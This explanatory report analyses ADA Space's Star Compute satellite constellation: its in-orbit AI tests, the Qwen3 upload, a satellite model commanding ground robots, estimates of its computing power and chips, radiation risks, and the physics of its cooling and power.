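On 10 November 2025 the image model surveyed 189 square kilometres of a city in northwest China, an area about 14 kilometres across, and identified bridges and sports grounds despite heavy snow. (江 and 陈 give the year as 2024, which must be a slip, because the satellites were not yet in orbit.) The area and the snow are the only details of the test's difficulty. Without a count of the bridges the model missed or falsely identified, it can't be compared with a model on the ground.

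Two days later, the satellites were taking routine pictures when a model found a fire, also in the northwest. *三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁, 贾 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model marked the burning point and the extent of the smoke, and classified the cause as probable straw burning. Nobody had set up the fire as a test, so the result is more persuasive than a prepared demonstration. But it is a single detection, reported without a false-alarm rate or the time a warning took to reach the ground.

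On 6 February 2026, three satellites worked together to find ice-covered bodies of water. The test showed that they could complete the whole process of taking pictures, processing them on board, passing data between satellites, running the model and sending down the result. The published account does not cover how accurately the model outlined the water or whether three satellites finished sooner than one would have.

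Gamma-ray bursts are flashes of very energetic radiation from collapsing stars and merging neutron stars. Many last only seconds and their afterglow fades quickly, so astronomers need prompt alerts to point other telescopes at them. The astronomical model classifies signals from the X-ray detectors on two of the satellites. According to 江 and 陈, it identifies events with 99 percent accuracy, cuts processing time from hours to seconds, and reduces the data sent down from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth as much.

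The time saved matters more than the data saved. A radio link of 1 gigabit per second could send 500 megabytes in four seconds, so the detectors were hardly overloading it. The 99 percent accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what signals the model had to sort. If only 10 in every 1,000 were real bursts, a model that rejected every signal would be 99 percent accurate but find none of them. Counts of real bursts found, bursts missed and false alarms would show how well the model performs, but the lab's published results don't include them.

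By February 2026, the team had set up links between six of the 12 satellites in orbit. It did not report how fast the links were or how long they lasted, so the 100 gigabits a second quoted at the launch is a design figure. Reports from May 2025 that described all 12 satellites as already interconnected were premature.

The links to the ground may have been the more practical advance. Engineers gave every payload and ground station an internet protocol (IP) address so they could exchange data as computers on the internet do. Before that, 何 and 盛 write, the team had to split the connection between satellites and ground into three segments and run more than 500 checks. It sometimes had to find a single wrong byte in hundreds of megabytes of data.

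### The Qwen3 upload

In November 2025, ADA Space uploaded Alibaba's Qwen3 to Group 01. According to 温, the company describes this as the first time anyone had uploaded a general-purpose large model from the ground to a satellite already in orbit. This claim excludes models that were on board at launch and specialised ones such as the lab's image model.

The Qwen3 model in orbit was probably the smallest version, which has 600 million parameters. Zhejiang Lab lists a Qwen language model of that size among the six models uploaded to the same satellites, and both organisations are most likely describing the same upload. If so, the model has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B.

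A small model is also much easier to upload. If the radio link to the satellite carries 10 megabits per second and each parameter takes one byte, the small model would need eight minutes, which fits into a single pass over a ground station. Qwen3-32B would need just over seven hours, or 43 ten-minute passes.

The model reached the satellite and ran. ADA Space has not published the model's speed in orbit or compared its answers with those of the same model on the ground. The answers should be practically identical unless radiation corrupts the satellite's memory, so data on speed and on reliability over months would be more useful.

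### A model in orbit controls robots on the ground

ADA Space's next demonstration used a satellite as a remote brain for machines on the ground. It announced the result on 3 April 2026 at a space computing conference in Beijing. 凤凰网 describes the steps:

1. A user enters an instruction on the ground.
2. A language model on a satellite works out what the machine should do.
3. The satellite sends the commands down.
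4. The machine carries them out and reports its state back, so that the model can respond.

The commands passed through OpenClaw, open-source software that lets AI models operate other programs and devices. ADA Space calls the machines "silicon-based agents", its term for robots and other AI-driven devices. The company did not name the satellite, but Group 01 is the most likely candidate because Qwen3 was already running there.

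CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, ran 19 checks on the system, and it passed all of them. The checks covered the whole route from the instruction to the machine's feedback, so they are reasonable evidence that each step works. CAICT also helped organise the conference, which doesn't invalidate its tests but did give it some interest in a successful event.

A pass rate is a weak measure of how useful the system would be. The delay between an instruction and a robot's movement also matters a lot, as does what happens when the connection drops. A satellite stays in range of a ground station for only minutes at a time, so a robot that depends on one satellite would soon have to wait for its next pass. It is also unclear whether the machines received their commands directly from space or through a ground station and an ordinary network. Only a direct connection would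 help a robot in a desert with no mobile coverage.

### Group 03

The five satellites of Group 03, which ADA Space completed on 13 November 2026, are to form a network with Groups 01 and 02, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026). The article gives no launch date beyond "soon" and does not name a rocket.

No report of a launch had appeared by 5 December 2026, so the five Group 03 satellites are most likely still on the ground. This is not a sign of trouble, since Group 02 launched six weeks after its send-off ceremony, and the same interval would put Group 03's launch in late December. If all five reach orbit, Star Compute will have 25 satellites.

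## What processors do they carry, and how much computing power do they add?

The eight satellites add about 45 POPS of nominal computing power to Star Compute, nine times as much as Group 01 has. One satellite, the Libra 32P, probably accounts for about 70 percent of that. ADA Space has not named the chip in the Libra 32P, and the processors in the other seven are also unidentified.

### How the 50 POPS divide up

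ADA Space puts the programme's total after the launch at about 50 POPS, 智通财经 reports. 东方财富网's *总算力规模达近50POPS！ 全球在轨最大算力星座在中国* (2026) and ACN Newswire's press release *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026) both give "nearly 50", so the exact figure is probably a little lower. 翁 gave the same total on 17 October, three days after the launch and more than a month before CAICT's results came out, so it must be a sum of ratings rather than a measurement made in orbit.

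Only one of the eight has a published figure of its own, the 32 PFLOPS in FP8 mentioned earlier. 界面新闻's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) identifies this satellite as the Libra 32P. Subtraction gives a rough idea of the rest:

1. Star Compute has about 50 POPS in total.
2. Group 01 has 5, which leaves 45 for the eight new satellites.
3. The Libra 32P has 32, which leaves 13 for the other seven.
4. Those seven therefore average about 1.9 POPS each.

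This sum assumes that all of Group 01 still works and that ADA Space counts it in full. The assumption hardly matters, because Group 01 is a small part of the total. If ADA Space had left out half of Group 01 because it had failed, the seven would share 15.5 POPS instead of 13.

The units matter more, because the sum mixes a floating-point rate with what is probably a whole-number total. On many AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, the two 8-bit rates are the same, so mixing them doesn't change the total. Some newer chips are much slower with whole numbers because their designers used the space for floating-point circuits. ADA Space could also have used a 16-bit rate for its total, which would typically halve the Libra 32P's contribution.

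| Assumption | Libra 32P | Other seven together | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 50, with 8-bit rates added as equals | 32 POPS | 13 POPS | 1.9 POPS |
| Total of 48 ("nearly 50"), added the same way | 32 POPS | 11 POPS | 1.6 POPS |
| Total of 50, with the Libra 32P at a 16-bit rate | 16 POPS | 29 POPS | 4.1 POPS |

The first row is the simplest reading and probably close to the truth. On that reading, the failure of this one satellite would cut the programme's nominal computing power by nearly two-thirds.

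### The Libra models

At the Tai'an event a year before the launch, ADA Space presented a different satellite for Group 02. According to Taibo Network, it was the Libra 10, with more than 10 POPS. Eight Libra 10s would have had more than 80 POPS, nearly twice what the group has, but ADA Space didn't promise that all eight satellites would be that model.

At most one of the other seven satellites can be a full Libra 10, since two would need more than 20 POPS and only about 13 are left. If one is, the remaining six share less than 3 POPS, or about 0.5 each, which is close to the average in Group 01. Dongfang Tiansuan supplied six of the computers, so Group 02 may consist of two powerful satellites with ADA Space's own computers and six modest ones with Dongfang Tiansuan's. About 2 POPS for each of the seven would fit the total equally well, and ADA Space already has a payload of that size.

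ADA Space has developed seven generations of AI payload and has an eighth step in mind:

| Generation | Nominal computing power |
|---|---|
| First | More than 5 TOPS |
| Second | More than 7 TOPS |
| Third | More than 21 TOPS |
| Fourth | 248 TOPS |
| Fifth | 744 TOPS |
| Sixth | 2 POPS |
| Seventh | At least 10 POPS |
| Future | About 100 POPS |

In May 2026, ADA Space expected to put its seventh-generation computers into satellites launching that year. The Libra 32P has more than three times that generation's minimum computing power, possibly because it carries several payloads. The fifth generation is rated at exactly three times the fourth, which suggests that ADA Space builds some of its stronger computers by combining existing modules.

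"Libra" is a model name, and none of the eight satellites has it in its name. The Libra 32P must therefore also be one of the eight, but ADA Space has not said which.

### What is known about the chips

Neither ADA Space's announcement nor the published CAICT results give the chip model or maker. The company does say that the general design of its AI payloads combines a GPU and an FPGA. The GPU, a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, runs the AI models. The FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, handles control and telemetry and prepares the data. Engineers can also give the FPGA new functions in orbit by sending up a file with a new circuit layout from the ground station.

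The ratings of the older payloads are better clues. Nvidia sells a family of small computers called Jetson for robots and other machines. It rates the Jetson Xavier NX at 21 TOPS and the Jetson AGX Orin Industrial, a version for harsh conditions, at 248. Those are also the ratings of ADA Space's third- and fourth-generation payloads, and the fifth generation's 744 TOPS is the combined rating of three Orin Industrial modules. Four satellites with three modules each and eight with one each would have 20 modules and 4.96 POPS, which rounds to the 5 POPS published for Group 01.

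The earlier payloads probably used Jetson modules, since a match on a number as unusual as 248 is fairly strong evidence. The match provides very little evidence about the Libra 32P, which would need 129 of these modules.

Other satellite makers are more open. Zhejiang Lab's July 2026 satellite, Jitian Star A-04, carries a MetaX GPU, which 上观新闻's *太空多了颗“上海芯”！力箭一号“一箭五星”发射成功，国产GPU算力入轨* (2026) describes as domestic in its headline. ADA Space would have had the same reason to advertise a Chinese chip. Its silence could mean the chip is foreign, but it could equally mean a supplier asked for confidentiality.

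### The resemblance to an Nvidia server

The Libra 32P has the same rated computing power as Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 GPUs. Nvidia rates the server at 32 PFLOPS in FP8, with a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts. ADA Space describes the satellite's cooling system as 10-kilowatt class. The server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than the roughly 512 gigabytes needed for full-parameter training of Qwen3-32B by a common method.

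These matches don't identify the chip. Many combinations of chips reach 32, which is a round number in computing because designers tend to double things. Ten kilowatts is the class of the cooling loop, not a measurement of what the processors draw. Eight H100s use only 5.6 kilowatts by themselves. The rest of the server's power goes to its other processors, networking and fans, some of which a satellite could do without.

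There are at least three candidates:

- **H100.** The United States has required a licence for its sale to China since 2022, so ADA Space would have had trouble buying it openly.
- **H200.** This newer Nvidia chip has more memory and the same FP8 rating. The United States opened a route for licensed sales to China in January 2026, about eight months before the satellites left the factory.
- **A Chinese chip.** Huawei, for example, announced the Ascend 950PR for early 2026 with a rating of 1 PFLOPS in FP8. A satellite would need 32 of them, and to stay within 10 kilowatts each could use only about 310 watts, including its share of everything else on board.

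The Chinese option looks difficult with that particular chip, but not impossible if the satellite never runs all of them at full speed.

### Why 32 PFLOPS may really be 16

Nvidia reaches 32 PFLOPS for its server by assuming that half of the model's parameters are zero. The chip can skip those zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, a pattern called structured sparsity.

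Suppose four parameters are 0.7, 0, −0.2 and 0, and the four inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 4. The chip has to multiply each input by its parameter and add up the results. Since two parameters are zero, it only needs to calculate 0.7 × 3 and −0.2 × 2 and add them to get 1.7. The rating includes all four multiplications, even though the chip did only two.

Most language models have few parameters that are exactly zero. Developers can create the pattern in a model by setting its smaller parameters to zero, then retraining it to recover some of the lost accuracy. Without that step, a DGX H100 peaks at 16 PFLOPS in FP8. Full-parameter training benefits least, because each update would normally make the zeros nonzero again.

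ADA Space has not said which convention its 32 PFLOPS follows. If the Libra 32P resembles a DGX H100, its useful speed in training could be much lower than the headline:

| Step | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Headline rating, FP8 with sparsity | 32 PFLOPS |
| FP8 without sparsity | 16 PFLOPS |
| 16-bit arithmetic, which many training runs still use | 8 PFLOPS |
| 40 percent of that, after waiting for memory and for other chips | 3.2 PFLOPS |

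The 40 percent is typical of a well-run training job on the ground. Meta, for instance, reported 38 to 43 percent for its Llama 3 model. A satellite could do worse if its processors have to slow down to save power or stay cool.

界面新闻 says the CAICT tests help the industry distinguish "paper" computing power from what is really available in orbit, but the published figure of 32 PFLOPS is the nominal one. Neither CAICT nor ADA Space has published how many tokens the satellite processed per second during training, which would let anyone work out the sustained rate.

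### What radiation does to the chips

In orbit, a commercial chip is exposed to fast charged particles that the atmosphere would stop before they reached the ground. When one crosses the silicon, it knocks electrons loose along its path. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It does no permanent damage, and the cell works normally once the computer rewrites the correct value.

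The effect depends on which bit flips. If the particle flips the last bit of the number 1 in the common FP8 format described earlier, the value becomes 1.125, which would hardly affect an AI model. If it flips the top bit of the exponent, the value becomes 256. During inference, the satellite can fix a damaged parameter by reloading the original. Training is more vulnerable because the parameters keep changing, and a very wrong value can spread through the gradients to many others before anyone notices.

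Particles can also freeze a whole chip until it restarts, or cause latch-up, an unintended current path that can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Over years, the accumulated radiation dose changes how the transistors switch. Radiation in the Libra 32P's orbit is fairly mild for space, though some orbits get less. On every lap the satellite passes near both poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection, and it sometimes crosses the South Atlantic, where the inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground.

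#### How often errors happen

Google has published some of the most relevant radiation measurements. To prepare for Suncatcher, its AI satellite project, it tested its Trillium TPU, a data-centre chip for AI, in a proton beam. Google expected a shielded chip to receive about 750 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years in orbit. The memory, the most sensitive part, began to behave irregularly only after 2,000 rad, and one chip took 15,000 rad without permanent failure. This is good evidence that a modern AI chip can survive the radiation dose of a normal mission.

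Google also estimated that radiation would cause about one failure in every 10 million inferences if the chip performs one a second. That is roughly one failure per chip every 116 days, or one about every two weeks on a satellite with eight such chips.

On those assumptions, the Libra 32P's training run of 45 minutes and 33 seconds had only about a 0.2 percent chance of a failure. The run is therefore weak evidence that the satellite withstands radiation well, because even a poorly protected one would probably have completed it. A month of continuous training would be a much better test, because about two failures would be expected in that time. The estimate is for a different chip and for Google's planned orbit at about 650 km, where radiation is somewhat stronger than at the satellites' 519 to 536 km.

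Chips fail on the ground too. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one per chip every six years. Google's estimated failure rate in orbit is nearly 20 times as high. Meta's figure also includes software and network faults, so the real gap in chip failures is probably larger.

Storage may be a weaker point than the processors. Hewlett Packard Enterprise flew ordinary servers on the International Space Station from 2017 to 2019, and nine of their 20 solid-state drives failed. A satellite that trains a model needs reliable drives to save its progress.

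#### The usual defences

Shielding stops electrons and slower protons, but gets heavy quickly. Stopping a 100-million-electronvolt proton takes nearly 4 centimetres of aluminium, which weighs about 100 kg per square metre. Cosmic rays often have much more energy, so designers accept that some particles will get through and try to limit the damage.

Error-correcting memory corrects most single flips. A common version stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data and uses them to find a flipped bit and flip it back. It can detect two flipped bits in the same group but not correct them. The computer therefore also has to read through its memory regularly and correct any errors, or a second particle may hit the same group before the first error is corrected.

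For the most important functions, designers use three copies of a circuit and take the majority answer. Doing this for the whole AI computer would cut the Libra 32P's useful computing power to a third, so triplication makes more sense for the small processor that keeps the satellite pointing the right way and its battery charged. The AI processors can restart after a crash instead. If a training run saves all its values every ten minutes, a crash sets it back by at most ten minutes of work plus the time to reload.

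ADA Space says its designs use hardened core chips, error-correcting memory, backup modules and storage spread over several places, with software that looks for faults and works around them. These are standard, sensible measures. The company hasn't published error counts, restarts or failed components for any of its satellites, although Group 01 had been in orbit for 17 months when Group 02 launched and must have produced plenty of such data.

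### Is this the largest computing constellation in orbit?

ADA Space says Star Compute has the most computing power of any computing constellation in orbit, and ACN Newswire adds that the Libra 32P has the highest nominal computing power of any single satellite. Both claims come from the company. 智通财经's account of the announcement presents the constellation claim separately from the three results that CAICT confirmed.

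No official body ranks computing power in orbit, so the best test is how much hardware a rival would need to match it.

| Rival | AI hardware | What it would take to match 50 POPS |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud, a US company | One H100 on its first satellite, launched in November 2025 | 13 H100s, or 25 without counting sparsity |
| Google's Suncatcher | TPU prototype in orbit | 28 chips, if they are Trillium TPUs |
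| Chinese test satellites of July 2026 | MetaX GPU on one, servers on another | About 17 POPS on each of the three |
| SpaceX's Starmind | 72-GPU system due to launch in 2027 | Probably part of one satellite |

Starcloud's first satellite carries an H100, which Nvidia rates at about 4 PFLOPS in FP8 with sparsity, an eighth of the Libra 32P's figure. Google's spacecraft are harder to compare because Google hasn't described them in the same units. Its published plan was for two prototypes, and each would need 14 Trillium chips for the pair to match Star Compute. If ADA Space's total counts sparsity and Google's rating doesn't, each would need seven, which is still a lot for a prototype.

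The July satellites are also unlikely to come close to matching Star Compute. *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026) describes all three as experiments. Jitian Star A-04 tests how well a Chinese GPU works in space and whether the satellite can plan its own tasks. Chenguang-1 tests servers and their cooling, and Gande-1 01 identifies and tracks small pieces of debris. Their makers have not published computing power figures, but each satellite would need more than half the computing power of a Libra 32P to match Star Compute, and its maker would surely have advertised that much.

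The claim is therefore probably right for satellites whose main purpose is AI computing, but it may not hold for satellites in general. SpaceX's Starlink network has roughly 10,000 internet satellites, all with processors that steer radio beams and route data. If these averaged 5 TOPS each, less than a recent smartphone has, they would total 50 POPS. SpaceX doesn't publish their computing power, and much of the hardware couldn't run an AI model. But a network that isn't considered a computing constellation may well have the most raw computing power in orbit. The computing power of military satellites is also unknown.

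ADA Space may not keep the lead for long. Nvidia has announced a computing system for SpaceX's planned Starmind AI satellites, and other spacecraft may also use it (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). The system, Kyber Galaxy, fits 72 Vera Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the space they normally take up, and the first is due to launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*).

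On the ground, a rack of 72 of these GPUs is rated at about 1,200 PFLOPS in FP8. If the space version keeps that speed, a single system will have about 24 times the computing power of all 20 Star Compute satellites combined. It may well run more slowly in orbit to limit power use and heat, but even at 5 percent of that speed it would have more computing power than the 20 satellites. Kyber Galaxy has not yet flown, however, while the Libra 32P has already trained a model in space.

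### Next to a data centre on the ground

The whole Star Compute programme's 50 POPS match the rated performance of just over one and a half DGX H100 servers, which would fill only part of one data-centre rack.

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis began operating in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. With sparsity, their combined rating is roughly 400,000 PFLOPS in FP8, or 8,000 times the nominal total of Star Compute's 20 satellites. ADA Space would need 12,500 satellites like the Libra 32P to match it, more than four times as many as it plans to launch. Several companies have since built larger data centres.

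The gap is even wider in practice for training. The GPUs in a data centre exchange data over short, very fast cables, and one job can use thousands of them. The 20 satellites are hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. For a large training job, Star Compute is therefore better thought of as one 32 PFLOPS satellite and 19 much smaller ones than as a single 50 POPS machine.

The comparison with a data centre matters much less for processing pictures in orbit, since the satellite only has to keep up with its cameras. An image model with 8 billion parameters might cut a 1-gigabyte picture, at one byte per pixel, into about 5,000 tiles and turn each into 256 tokens, or nearly 1.3 million tokens in all. At 16 billion operations per token, processing the whole picture takes about 20,000 trillion operations.

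If each satellite sustains a tenth of its rating, the Libra 32P finishes the picture in about six seconds, while a satellite with 1.9 POPS needs nearly two minutes. If a camera takes a new picture every ten seconds, the Libra 32P could process every picture in full detail, but each smaller satellite could process only about one in ten. The smaller satellites could still keep up by first using a much lighter model to discard cloud and empty sea, or by sending some of their pictures to the Libra 32P over the laser links.

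## How are the processors powered and cooled?

Solar panels supply the electricity, and a pumped liquid carries the processors' heat to radiator panels that unfold from the satellite. ADA Space describes this cooling system as 10-kilowatt class, and CAICT reported in November 2026 that it works. The announcements don't give any panel sizes, but physics can be used to estimate that a satellite running at 10 kilowatts needs roughly 9 to 14 square metres of radiator panel and about 30 square metres of solar panel. Six of the eight satellites have much smaller solar panels, so the Libra 32P is probably the only one that needs the system.

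### Why heat limits computing in orbit

The vacuum around a satellite insulates it like the gap in a vacuum flask, so its computer's heat can leave only as radiation.

The cold of space helps cool a satellite because deep space sends almost no heat back to the radiator. It can't draw heat out the way cold air or water would, though Cheng Bin, an aerospace researcher at Tsinghua University, calls space a natural cold store at −269 °C (北京日报, *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证*, 2026).

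A 400 kg satellite made mostly of aluminium, with a 10-kilowatt computer running and no way to lose heat, would warm by 1 °C every 36 seconds. Starting at 20 °C, it would reach 100 °C in 48 minutes.

A satellite also radiates heat from its outer surface. A cube one metre on each side can emit about 2.5 kilowatts at 27 °C, minus the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Small satellites with modest computers can therefore often do without unfolding radiators, but 10 kilowatts is too much for the outer surface alone. In April 2026, experts listed heat among the problems that had no satisfactory answer, along with cost, networking and business models, according to 杨's *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* (2026).

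### From the chip to the radiator

A liquid loop that feeds unfolding radiators, like ADA Space's, normally works as follows:

1. Each processor sits against a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside. Heat passes from the chip into the metal and then into the liquid.
2. A pump pushes the warm liquid through pipes towards the outside of the satellite.
3. The liquid crosses the hinge of the folded-out panel through a flexible hose or a rotating joint.
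4. Tubes spread the heat over the panel, whose surface radiates it into space as infrared light.
5. The cooled liquid returns to the cold plates.

The pump doesn't have to move much liquid. Water that warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips can carry away 10 kilowatts of heat at a flow of about a quarter of a litre per second, roughly what a kitchen tap delivers.

The announcements don't identify the liquid coolant. The International Space Station uses ammonia in its outside loops, mainly because water would freeze there. With the computer off and only the Earth's infrared glow to heat it, the panel eventually cools to about −90 °C. Ammonia freezes at −78 °C, so engineers have to keep an ammonia loop warmer than that. The loop also has to be strong, because keeping ammonia liquid at 57 °C takes about 24 atmospheres of pressure.

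In some designs, the liquid boils at the chips and condenses in the panel. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat, so less than 9 grams of ammonia per second could carry 10 kilowatts. This allows a smaller pump, but engineers have to control a mixture of liquid and vapour in weightlessness, where bubbles don't rise. *太空算力2026年度十大成果发布 涵盖激光通信、抗辐照芯片等* (金融界, 2026) reports that a Beijing innovation centre's October 2026 list of the year's ten main results in space computing includes a pumped system of this type, together with a flexible radiator of about 100 square metres. The list doesn't connect the system with ADA Space. That company's term "liquid-cooled" suggests a loop that stays liquid, but doesn't rule out boiling.

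#### Heat pipes and flexible panels

The liquid can pass its heat to heat pipes instead of flowing through the whole panel. Heat pipes are sealed tubes containing a little fluid, which evaporates at the warm end and condenses at the cold end. A porous lining then draws the fluid back without a pump. *Design and performance analysis of converging heat pipe radiator* describes heat pipes as a conventional choice for high-power spacecraft because they are light and conduct heat well. The paper's design saves more mass by narrowing each pipe towards its far end.

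A panel with many heat pipes also tolerates damage better. If debris punctures one pipe, the panel loses a small part of its capacity, whereas a hole in the main loop could drain all the coolant.

Engineers can test such a radiator on the ground by putting it in a vacuum chamber and surrounding it with heaters that imitate the Sun and the Earth. *Infrared cage thermal balance test of high-power spacecraft heat pipe radiator* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind at different pump speeds and with changing heat from outside. The tests covered both steady conditions and sudden changes. Sudden changes matter for a computing satellite because its heat output jumps whenever a large job starts.

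Chenguang-1, the Beijing test satellite launched in July 2026, has a flexible radiator made with graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well along its surface. 北京日报 reports that the radiator has to cool a server with eight AI processors. The Nvidia server whose rating the Libra 32P matches also has eight, but the article doesn't give the power of Chenguang-1's server.

### How large the radiator has to be

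The heat that one square metre of surface radiates is

$$q = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> W/m²K⁴, and *ε* is the emissivity. The emissivity compares the surface with a perfect radiator, which has a value of 1. White paint and other common radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

At 300 K (27 °C), such a surface emits 413 watts per square metre. Radiating ten kilowatts therefore takes about 24 square metres of surface, which a 12-square-metre panel can provide if it radiates from both sides. The heat emitted rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a panel at 330 K, a tenth hotter, emits 46 percent more per square metre and can be about a third smaller.

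The panel also absorbs heat. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun stays on roughly the same side of the satellite, so the panel can stay nearly edge-on to the Sun. If one side faced the Sun directly and had a coating that absorbs a fifth of the sunlight, it would take in 272 watts per square metre, which would offset most of the heat that side could radiate at 300 K.

Heat from the Earth is harder to avoid because the planet fills so much of the view. A vertical panel in orbit absorbs about 56 watts of the Earth's infrared per square metre on each side. Reflected sunlight adds little when the ground below is in twilight.

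| Panel temperature | Heat emitted per m² on each side | Two-sided panel for 10 kW | Same panel, allowing for the Earth's heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 413 W | 12.1 m² | 14.0 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 605 W | 8.3 m² | 9.1 m² |

A real panel would be somewhat larger, because its surface is cooler between the pipes than directly above them.

SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite has 110 square metres of liquid-cooled radiator for an average power of 120 kilowatts, according to 中财网's *SpaceX AI1卫星点燃太空算力新风口* (2026). That is 9.2 square metres per 10 kilowatts, almost exactly the lower result in the table. The article relays a stockbroker's summary, so it only modestly supports that result.

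The chips limit how hot the panel can run. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so each stage from chip to panel has to be cooler than the one before. If the chips must stay below 85 °C and the panel averages 57 °C, the total temperature drop between them must be less than 28 degrees. The liquid may account for ten of those degrees because it warms as it passes the chips. A hotter panel would leave a smaller difference, so engineers would need better cold plates or a faster pump. Chips also waste more power and wear out sooner when they run hot.

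Mass is the other constraint. The large radiators on the International Space Station weigh roughly 14 kg per square metre, including the mechanism that unfolds them. At that rate, a panel of 9 to 14 square metres would weigh 130 to 200 kg. The ten satellites on the October rocket averaged less than 400 kg each, so either ADA Space's panel is much lighter per square metre than the station's radiators or the Libra 32P is much heavier than the other satellites. The announcements don't give the mass of the panel or the satellite.

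### Where the electricity comes from

Sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. Solar cells that convert 30 percent of it produce about 408 watts per square metre, so 10 kilowatts requires about 25 square metres of cells. If wiring and electronics lose a tenth of the power and ageing reduces it by another tenth, the area needed rises to about 30 square metres. The satellite's pumps, laser terminals and other equipment also need power.

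The best solar cells for space use gallium arsenide and are about 30 percent efficient. They are expensive, but traditional silicon cells are less efficient and don't last as long (黄, *空天动能*, 2026). The article profiles a Hunan company that says its silicon panels cost at least 80 percent less than gallium arsenide ones. Solar panels make up about a fifth of a satellite's cost, so the saving would be considerable for anyone planning thousands of satellites.

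Six of the eight October satellites use silicon solar cells. Xinghan Juneng, a Shanghai company, delivered their flexible panels in May 2026, according to 陈's *6颗算力卫星发射升空 星瀚聚能太阳翼电池阵批量交付入轨* (2026). Each satellite has slightly more than 4 square metres of panels. The company's first-generation cells are 19.5 percent efficient, and an earlier set lost less than 5 percent of its output in two years in orbit.

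At that efficiency, 4 square metres of solar cells produce just over 1 kilowatt in full sunlight. Running a 10-kilowatt computer continuously would take about 38 square metres, so none of these six satellites can run one for long.

The satellites with silicon panels probably don't carry a Libra 32P. 陈 doesn't say which satellites these are, but they are most likely the six with Dongfang Tiansuan's computers. 上海科技 lists a peak of about 2 PFLOPS for each computer. If the computers use as much power per PFLOPS as a 10-kilowatt Libra 32P would, each draws about 600 watts, which a 1-kilowatt panel can supply.

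The seven satellites other than the Libra 32P are rated at roughly 13 POPS in total. If the different 8-bit units are treated as equal, Dongfang Tiansuan's six computers account for about 12 of that, which leaves about 1 for the eighth satellite. The Libra 32P is therefore probably the only satellite in the group with a computer that needs 10 kilowatts of cooling.

Little is known about the Libra 32P's power supply. It may have 30 square metres of solar panels and run its processors continuously, or have fewer panels and run them in bursts from a battery. A 10-kilowatt job lasting 45 minutes, about as long as its training run, would use 7.5 kilowatt-hours, which roughly 50 kg of lithium-ion batteries can store.

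#### One panel for both jobs

*Power generation and radiation refrigeration integrated system for high-power calculation satellite*, a Chinese patent application, describes a panel that is both a solar panel and a radiator. One face has solar cells, the other radiates heat from a closed pumped loop, and the body of the panel insulates the two faces from each other. The application has no known link to ADA Space.

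This arrangement suits a dawn-dusk orbit especially well, because one face can stay in sunlight and the other in shade. The two faces also need similar areas. At 300 K, a one-sided radiator needs about 28 square metres to shed 10 kilowatts, allowing for the Earth's heat, and the solar cells need 25 to 30. The drawback is that the radiator has only half the radiating surface of a separate panel of the same size, which could use both sides.

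### Batteries and the shadow season

A satellite at this height, in an orbit that passes over places near local noon and midnight, spends about 36 minutes of every 95-minute lap in the Earth's shadow. To run a 10-kilowatt computer through each shadow period, its battery would have to deliver 6 kilowatt-hours, about 5,500 times a year. Engineers use only part of a battery's capacity when it has to survive that many cycles. If they used 30 percent, the satellite would need a 20 kilowatt-hour battery weighing more than 100 kg. It would also need bigger solar panels to recharge the battery during the sunlit part of each lap.

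The dawn-dusk orbit keeps the satellites out of Earth's shadow for about nine months of the year. At this height, they start to cross the shadow when the Sun is more than about 22.5 degrees from perpendicular to the orbital plane. That angle depends on the 23.4-degree tilt of Earth's axis and the orbit's 7.5-degree tilt away from the poles. Around one solstice the tilts partly cancel, and the angle is only 16 degrees. Around the other they add up to 31 degrees.

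For the October satellites, the shadow season most likely falls around the December solstice. Rockets from Jiuquan fly south to reach this kind of orbit because a northward flight would soon cross Mongolia. This one took off near sunset, so the satellites should travel south on the sunset side of the Earth and north on the sunrise side, which makes the two tilts add up in December. The season would then last from early November to early February, and each pass through the shadow would take up to 22 minutes at the solstice.

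Chenguang-1 flies in a dawn-dusk orbit at just over 700 km, where it has an eclipse season of about 11 weeks and spends up to 19 minutes of some orbits in shadow. 北京日报 therefore slightly overstates the case when it writes that the satellite gets sunlight around the clock.

The operator can equip the satellite with a battery for the season or pause the computer during each crossing. Pausing loses only about 5 percent of the year's computing time, so it may well be the better choice for training if the satellite saves its progress first. It would be worse for a satellite that has to spot fires at any moment.

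Fewer crossings between sunlight and shadow also mean less wear on the solar panels. 黄 says the panels' temperature swings between −100 °C and 100 °C as they make these crossings. This happens about 1,400 times a year in a dawn-dusk orbit instead of 5,500.

### What CAICT found

According to ADA Space's announcement of 25 November, reported by 智通财经, CAICT confirmed that the liquid loop and unfolding radiators are working normally in orbit and found that they can cool a 10-kilowatt-class computer running continuously.

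This is good evidence that the most delicate steps worked. The panels unfolded, the pump started and the loop apparently didn't leak. The evidence for 10 kilowatts is weaker, because ACN Newswire's English version describes the system only as "capable of meeting" the requirement. CAICT could have concluded this by running the computer at full power, or by running it at lower power and calculating the rest. 界面新闻 reports a major advance in thermal control but gives no temperatures or heat loads.

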